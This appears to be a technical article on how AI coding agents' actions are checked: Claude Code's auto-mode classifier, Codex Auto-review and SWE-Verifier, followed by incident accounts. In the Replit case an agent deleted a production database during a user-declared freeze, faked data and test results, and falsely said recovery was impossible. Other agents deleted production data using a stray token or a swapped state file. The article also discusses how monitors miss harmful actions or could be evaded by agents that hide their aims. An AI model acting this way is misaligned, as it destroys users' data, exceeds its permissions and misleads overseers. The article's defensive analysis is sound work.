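A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts concern harmless commands and even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50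 or more prompts. Auto mode's judge blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and the company that ran the study was promoting the alternative. Still, low stakes alone don't explain why the testers caught fewer commands as the session went on.

Many developers had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules covered every command that starts with `python`, which lets an agent do practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether.

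### What the judge reads

Anthropic calls its judge a classifier. According to Anthropic's manual page *permission modes*, it is a general Claude model with fixed instructions, originally Sonnet 4.6 and now Sonnet 5 by default. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's own prose and the tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages.

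Removing the prose stops the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already approved something similar. Removing the results keeps out hostile instructions that someone may have planted in a file.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with two other sets of inputs. It did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

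The classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`. The classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation but has since given the classifier more information. It now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness also runs `git status` and shows the classifier what would be lost.

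An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while the original request is still visible.

### From proposed action to verdict

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code decides in this order:

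1. It applies the developer's own rules. A deny rule blocks an action, and a narrow allow rule such as `npm test` approves one. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. It approves file reads and edits inside the project folder, with exceptions for protected files such as Git's own records and the shell's start-up files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

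The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is told to block when in doubt and answers in one word, without reasoning. The action goes ahead unless this stage flags it. If it is flagged, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the server can reuse most of the computation from the first.

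In one of Anthropic's examples, taken from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out a group by name and issued a command to delete them. The classifier would check this command against its blocking rules, then a list of exceptions, and finally the user's intent. It should block the deletion, because the command is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

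After a refusal, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. The engineering post describes stopping the run if no person is present, but in the current version the refused action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

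The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". This could prevent some of the constraint violations that Reddit users reported. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations, and if this removes the message that stated a limit, the classifier no longer enforces it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

The second step in the list also leaves a gap. Ordinary edits inside the project never reach the classifier, so it can't block them when a developer has asked for an analysis with no code changes. Claude Code has a separate plan mode that blocks edits until the developer approves a plan.

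### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' ordinary tool calls and misses on two sets of dangerous actions.

| Test set | Cases | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

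As in CodeShield, the second stage checks only what the first flags. It cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 but also let some dangerous actions through.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes and also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

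In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to the current manual, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch. The manual doesn't include a new miss rate.

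If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, as before, the classifier would catch about 8 of them at these rates and raise 40 false alarms, so about 17% of its blocks would be justified. That is twice the share calculated for CARE under the same assumption, although the rates come from different tests. A false alarm in auto mode usually makes the agent retry once and doesn't interrupt the developer.

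Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### How Codex divides the work

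OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that answers permission requests in the user's place. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, and only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits reach the reviewer. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay within those limits. The reviewer examines the other 720 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer way in 4 of those cases and asks the user in the other 3.

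| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network requests and writes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Information | User's messages, most tool calls, CLAUDE.md | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| Default | On for new terminal and VS Code sessions | Off |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the developer after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

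The Codex column is based on *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's Codex manual, except for the default, which comes from *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). Neither reviewer receives the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reviewer can open files to gather missing context, but rarely does.

Auto mode was also optional at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview for one type of subscription. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and later for interactive sessions on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data.

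Codex and Claude Code treat `rm -r old_reports` differently. Codex can run the command in its sandbox without review because it stays within the project folder. Claude Code sends it to the classifier, which can compare it with the request. Codex's sandbox, however, limits what a command can reach even without review. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which developers can combine with auto mode.

A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer receives the approval but may refuse again if the policy doesn't let the user override that kind of block.

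Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved themselves. The other 0.9% may not all be false alarms, because approval fatigue may have led employees to approve requests they should have rejected. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. The researchers don't give the number of cases, so this figure can't be compared closely with Anthropic's.

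Outside evaluators have tested these systems, although Anthropic arranged the tests. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, auto mode missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a comparison by Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review.

The comparison reveals little about Anthropic's classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks. Without review, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against Codex's model, which suggests that Auto-review stopped about 70% of those that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

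### Checking whether a step will help

An agent can waste time on permitted actions, such as editing the wrong file or announcing that it has finished before testing anything. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, based on Qwen3.5-4B, to judge whether an agent's next step is likely to help with its task.

The tool has a rule for choosing which steps deserve closer attention:

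1. The agent proposes an action, and the verifier scores it from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means an ideal next step, 0.5 means harmless but not useful, and 0 means clearly harmful or irrelevant.
2. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.2, the harness carries out the action.
3. If the score is lower, the agent generates alternatives. The verifier scores each one, and the harness carries out the action with the highest score.

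In the best version, each score takes two calls to the verifier. The first produces a checklist for the proposed action, with each item marked "must", "should" or "nice". An item might concern a missing prerequisite, the right file to edit, or a likely way for the action to fail. In the second call, the verifier scores the action on each item, gives a reason, and then assigns the overall score. The verifier has to predict the action's result because the action hasn't run yet.

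Zou and colleagues illustrate the value of a checklist with a bug in Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. One of its functions misidentified the addresses of Mercurial projects as Git addresses. The researchers asked a larger model to choose the agent's next step. Without a checklist, it chose to rewrite the file immediately, in a way that risked breaking other addresses. With a checklist of behaviour the fix had to preserve, it chose to test the reported addresses first. This is only one case, and the larger model also had access to what each step would produce, which the small verifier doesn't.

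The main test used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two models as agents. Costs are relative to the same agent without verification.

| Verification | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47% | 1.00× | 72.60% | 1.00× |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.27% | 3.35× | 72.67% | 3.99× |
| Every step, by untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.40% | 2.26× | 72.53% | 2.03× |
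| Selected steps, by SWE-Verifier | 77.20% | 1.09× | 74.27% | 1.13× |

SWE-Verifier requested alternatives on about 3.5% of steps. The gain is eight or nine tasks out of 500, only slightly more than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers chose the thresholds for the MiniMax agent on 202 tasks from the same benchmark, which may inflate its result. They excluded the verifier from the costs because they assumed a small local model is practically free.

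The saving is much clearer than the gain in solved tasks. Verifying every step means generating several actions each time and paying a model to compare them. Under the study's cost assumptions, doing this with the agent's own model as judge would pay for itself only if it shortened the agent's work by about 66%. The largest observed reduction was 19%.

Checking more often can make the results worse. The agent solved 68.48% of the 202 tasks with no verifier. With one trained version of the verifier, it solved 72.28% when the verifier intervened on 0.47% of steps, but 67.16% when it intervened on every step. Zou and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned from more varied examples and so has trouble ranking alternatives from a single model, which often differ only slightly.

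Which steps the judge checks also matters. In an earlier experiment with a larger judge, checking only when the agent was about to finish raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 76.6%, while checking every fifth step lowered it to 75.0%. Each setting had only one run, so the differences may be partly chance.

SWE-Verifier can't replace a permission check. Its instructions favour safe actions, but the experiments measured only solved tasks and cost. The harness also always carries out the highest-scoring action, even if all the alternatives are bad.

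### The case for judge models and the objections

A judge model's main advantage is that it can compare an action with the request. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested how well models do this by presenting each operation in two contexts, one that authorised it and one that forbade it. Three models judged both versions correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs, so the ability depends heavily on the model. Trębacz and colleagues also found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions.

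One objection is that a model, unlike a fixed rule, may allow an action in one conversation and refuse it in another that differs only in wording. Trębacz and colleagues concede that they gave up predictability for a reviewer that can handle cases no rule covers, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. OpenAI relies on its sandbox for firm limits, and Anthropic relies on its deny rules.

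The judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent. A Claude model reviews Claude's actions, and a GPT model reviews those of Codex. If both models take "clean up" as permission to delete, the review won't catch the mistake, just as a model's tests can repeat the misreading in its code. OpenAI argues that the two models have different jobs. The agent has to finish its task and may treat a permission request as an obstacle, while the judge only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic hides the agent's arguments from the judge. These measures make the judge less likely to adopt the agent's reasoning, but it can still make the same error on its own.

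A judge from another model family might make different errors, but neither company reports testing one. In SWE-Verifier, when a verifier checked every step, untrained Qwen did somewhat better as the verifier than the agent's own model when the agent was MiniMax, but no better when it was DeepSeek.

Neither reviewer fully protects against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well.

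Misleading text in files is another risk, and the vendors chose opposite designs for handling it. OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results, so it can check where a job's name came from, but it can also be exposed to hostile text in a file. It refused 99.3% of synthetic attacks of this kind that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate was 90.2% when attacks involving deletion and data tampering were included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor. OpenAI's testers also found cases where they could mislead the reviewer, which the company says it is fixing.

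Anthropic does not show tool results to the classifier, though the classifier does see the project's CLAUDE.md file. The agent still reads all tool results, so a separate scanner checks them for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. If the agent follows them anyway, the classifier judges the resulting action without having seen those instructions.

For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises developers to review Claude's actions themselves. Its experiment suggests that these reviews work best when the developer hasn't already answered dozens of prompts in the same session.

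## A deleted production database and the limits of checking one action at a time

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted an application's live database after the user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Replit runs a website where people build and publish applications by describing them to an agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start software companies.

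### What happened at Replit

Lemkin was delighted with the agent at first. By July 17 he had spent $607.70 beyond his monthly subscription, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test results, and then found the database gone. SaaStr later counted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies. The records were real, although the application was a demo, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

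Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and the project's standing instructions, in a file called `replit.md`, required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for explicit permission. SaaStr describes eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin giving the same number, but just after he complained that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it isn't clear what all eleven warnings were about.

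Some of the story comes only from text the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it. The table shows which parts Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in the statements Fortune (2025) and NDTV quote.

| Claim | Source | Masad's response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the live database | Lemkin and the agent's output | Confirmed, and called "unacceptable" |
| It did so during a freeze | Lemkin and the agent's output | Acknowledged the "code freeze" complaint |
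| It ran `npm run db:push` | The agent's output, in Lemkin's screenshots | No comment on the command |
| It "panicked" when the database appeared empty | The agent's output | No comment |
| Nobody could restore the data | The agent's output | Contradicted, since Replit keeps backups |

Lemkin tried a rollback on July 19 despite the agent's advice, and it worked. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which may explain the bad advice. Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem.

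The command is plausible because it is common in projects of this kind, but the evidence for it comes from an agent that was wrong about the rollback. The claim that the agent panicked is even weaker, because a model asked why it did something generates a likely-sounding reason, which is not a record of what caused the action.

### Three facts missing from the command

The command `npm run db:push` runs the script that the project has named `db:push`. By convention, a script with that name changes the database's structure to match a description in the code. If the description omits a table that the database has, the change can delete that table and everything in it.

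Several of the checks in earlier sections would have passed this command. Bash can parse it, npm is installed, and it has no options to verify. It contains no secret and matches no well-known attack. VS Code's default rules approve any npm script that the project defines. To flag the command, a check would have needed information about whether the database was live, whether Lemkin had forbidden changes, and whether anyone could restore the data.

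At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, which Lemkin hadn't realised. A check on whether the agent was working in development would have correctly found that it was, and allowed it to delete production data. Replit was better placed than Lemkin to know that the database was shared, because it hosted both the published application and its database.

The freeze on changes was stated in both the conversation and `replit.md`. A judge model that reads the user's messages, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, could have compared the command with the freeze, provided it recognised `db:push` as a change. Lemkin concluded that tools like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. On July 20 the agent broke another freeze seconds after he said this. A platform can enforce a freeze more reliably by removing the agent's write access to the database, because the command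 then fails however the agent interprets its instructions.

A check would have had to query the backup system directly about restoring the data, because relying on the agent would have given the wrong answer.

### A valid request with an ordinary credential

In a similar deletion in April 2026, there was no technical reason for the receiving service to reject the request. Jer Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. According to his article *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

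The agent used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to send Railway a `volumeDelete` instruction with the volume's ID. The request included a token, a string of characters that proves the sender has access to an account. The agent had found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the account.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions, handled the request exactly as it would one from a company's own deployment script. The token established that the sender had access to the account, but not that anyone at PocketOS wanted the volume deleted.

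A check on the command's text might have missed it too. CARE, the risk-scoring program, adds only 0.12 for a program that transfers data over a network. If nothing else in the `curl` command raised the score, the score would have stayed below 0.15 and CARE would have allowed the command. The volume's ID, a string of letters and digits, contained no reference to production.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Either way, this token had far more access than its job required.

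Crane also says that Cursor's instructions and his project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive operations. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway's account supports Crane's description of the request and the token, but the evidence for the agent's instructions and reasoning comes only from Crane and the agent's output.

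### How acceptable steps combine

In both of these cases, one command did the damage. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look fine. Suppose a developer wants a script that empties the `build` folder, which contains only files that the project can regenerate. The agent saves this line in the project's main folder as `clean.sh`:

```
rm -r ./*
```

The line deletes the visible contents of whichever folder the shell is in. The session then continues:

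1. The agent runs `cd build` and `bash ../clean.sh`, which empties the right folder.
2. It runs `cd ../reports` to read a report.
3. The developer asks for a fresh build, so the agent runs `bash ../clean.sh` again. The shell is still in `reports`, and the script deletes the reports.

The developer had asked for the script, and changing folders deletes nothing. The last command is identical to one that had worked. Catching the mistake would require knowing what the script contains, which folder is current, and which folder the developer meant.

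Comparing every action with every earlier one would be clumsy. A session of 200 actions contains 19,900 pairs, and even checking every pair could miss a failure like this one, which depends on three actions. A harness could more easily record relevant facts as the session proceeds, such as the current folder and which scripts delete files. Bui's OpenDev does something like this for edits with stale-read detection, which checks whether files have changed since the agent read them.

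A judge model can also look for dangerous sequences if it receives the earlier tool calls, as Claude Code's classifier does. It could then find the text of `clean.sh` in the history. But that text may be missing if the harness has shortened the conversation or the agent wrote the script in another session.

### The archive that changed what "destroy" meant

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost a production database through a real sequence of this kind. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses, and was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. Terraform keeps a record of the resources it manages, called a state file, and uses it to determine what to create or delete.

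Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes the steps:

1. He had moved to a new computer without the state file. Terraform therefore acted as if nothing existed and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already made some duplicates.
2. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder from his previous computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
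4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform's production systems. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time and proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. It argued that Terraform had created the duplicates, so Terraform should remove them.

The reasoning in the last step was sound for the state file in use an hour earlier. But the old file had since replaced it, so the command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

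Fortune (2026) names a setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake only created duplicates. The production systems were safe from `terraform destroy` until the old state file was restored.

A check on the command's text would probably have escalated it because of the word "destroy", but that might not have helped. Grigorev knew that the agent was about to run the command and let it go ahead because it seemed logical. He needed a list of what the command would delete. Terraform can produce one without deleting anything, and a harness could have compared it with the duplicates that the agent had identified earlier. The production database would have been on the deletion list but not among the duplicates.

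He blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent. He also says that Claude had advised him to keep the two sites' systems separate, and that he refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### The case for limiting the damage

Predicting whether an action is harmful can require knowing the user's wishes, the current state of several systems and the history of the session. Vendors can instead assume that some harmful actions will get through, and limit what those actions can do. *GoEX*, a 2024 paper by Patil, Zhang and colleagues, made an early case for this approach in language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to judge the code beforehand, so the software running the agent should let users undo actions and limit the damage from those that can't be undone.

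A simple formula shows the attraction. If an agent attempts *n* harmful actions, a check detects a share *d* of them, and each one that gets through costs *c* on average, then

expected loss = *n* × (1 − *d*) × *c*.

A check that detects 90% of harmful actions cuts the loss by 90%. A backup that reduces a loss of 100 hours to two cuts it by 98%, even if nobody predicted the deletion. Using both reduces the loss to 0.2% of the original. These figures are hypothetical, and they assume that the backup survives and can repair the damage.

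Separate credentials can prevent some damage. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the company now gives each published application its own production database. The agent can read a copy of it but can't change it. That rule would have blocked the deletion of Lemkin's data without anything having to judge `db:push` or the freeze. In July 2025 Replit expected to separate the databases for all users within weeks, but its current manual still has instructions for older applications that may use one database for both development and production.

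Separation also has to cover credentials the agent can find. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but a token on the same machine gave it access to production. A sandbox could have hidden the file with the token or blocked the connection to Railway. A token limited to managing domains would not have let the agent delete a volume.

A dry run shows an action's effects before they happen. At Replit, changes to the structure of the development database reach production when the user publishes. Before publishing, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval. The user can make a much better decision at this point than when shown only a command, but can still get it wrong. If someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, publishing drops the column's data. The rename in development does no harm by itself,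 so this is another loss that takes two steps.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway already held volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but deletions requested through its API took effect at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the same delay to API requests. The process marks the volume as scheduled for deletion at a set time, as Abdelwahab explains elsewhere, and the customer can cancel before then. The same `volumeDelete` request from Crane's incident would now be reversible. A two-day delay works well for a missing database, which users notice within minutes, but less well for a silent failure that nobody finds for a month.

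### Backups that go with the data

Backups helped in all three incidents, but none of the users could count on them at the time. The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Crane learned from Railway's documentation that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, so he restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the rest from separate disaster backups. Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared along with the database. AWS found one that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. By then, he had upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill.

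Grigorev concluded that a backup should not depend on the system it protects. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. He has also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, although he points out that anyone with enough access can turn it off, which would include an agent using his credentials.

He also tests whether the backups work. Every night, an automated process creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. It then stops the database, so he pays for storage but not for computing. A check for whether data is recoverable could use the result of that test, which is better evidence than the existence of a backup file. The nightly copy can still be almost a day old, so some work could be lost.

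Undo features can cover less than users expect. On Replit, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. The user can choose to include the development database, but restoring the production database requires a separate procedure.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Many effects of an agent's work can't be reversed by restoring a backup. Customers may already have read a mistaken email. If an agent posts an access key in public, the key's owner can cancel it but can't retrieve any data a stranger has already copied with it. Replit's separation of databases prevents the agent from changing production data, but the agent can still read that data and could put it somewhere it doesn't belong.

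Restoring a database doesn't undo the harm done while it was missing, either. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived at car rental desks to collect vehicles, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. His old backup was also missing some recent customers, and Stripe, the company that handled their payments, kept charging them for subscriptions even though their accounts no longer existed in PocketOS's database.

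A faulty release has similar effects. A team can restore the old version of the program in minutes, but by then the new one may have charged customers twice or saved their orders incorrectly. Someone has to find and correct those records one by one.

Delaying some of these actions can make them reversible for a while. A harness could hold an outgoing email for ten minutes, as some mail programs do, and let the user cancel it. The delay doesn't help if the agent needs the reply before it can continue. When an action can't wait, the remaining protection is a check beforehand or a limit on what the agent can reach, such as a list of permitted recipients.

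Reserving human review for irreversible actions would at least keep the number of approval prompts low. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a developer would get 80 requests per 10,000 actions and might read them with some care. But irreversible actions are hard to identify, since `npm run db:push` looks the same whether the database behind it is a disposable copy or the only one. The service that holds the data can best tell the difference, and could require a person's confirmation through a channel that the agent can't use.
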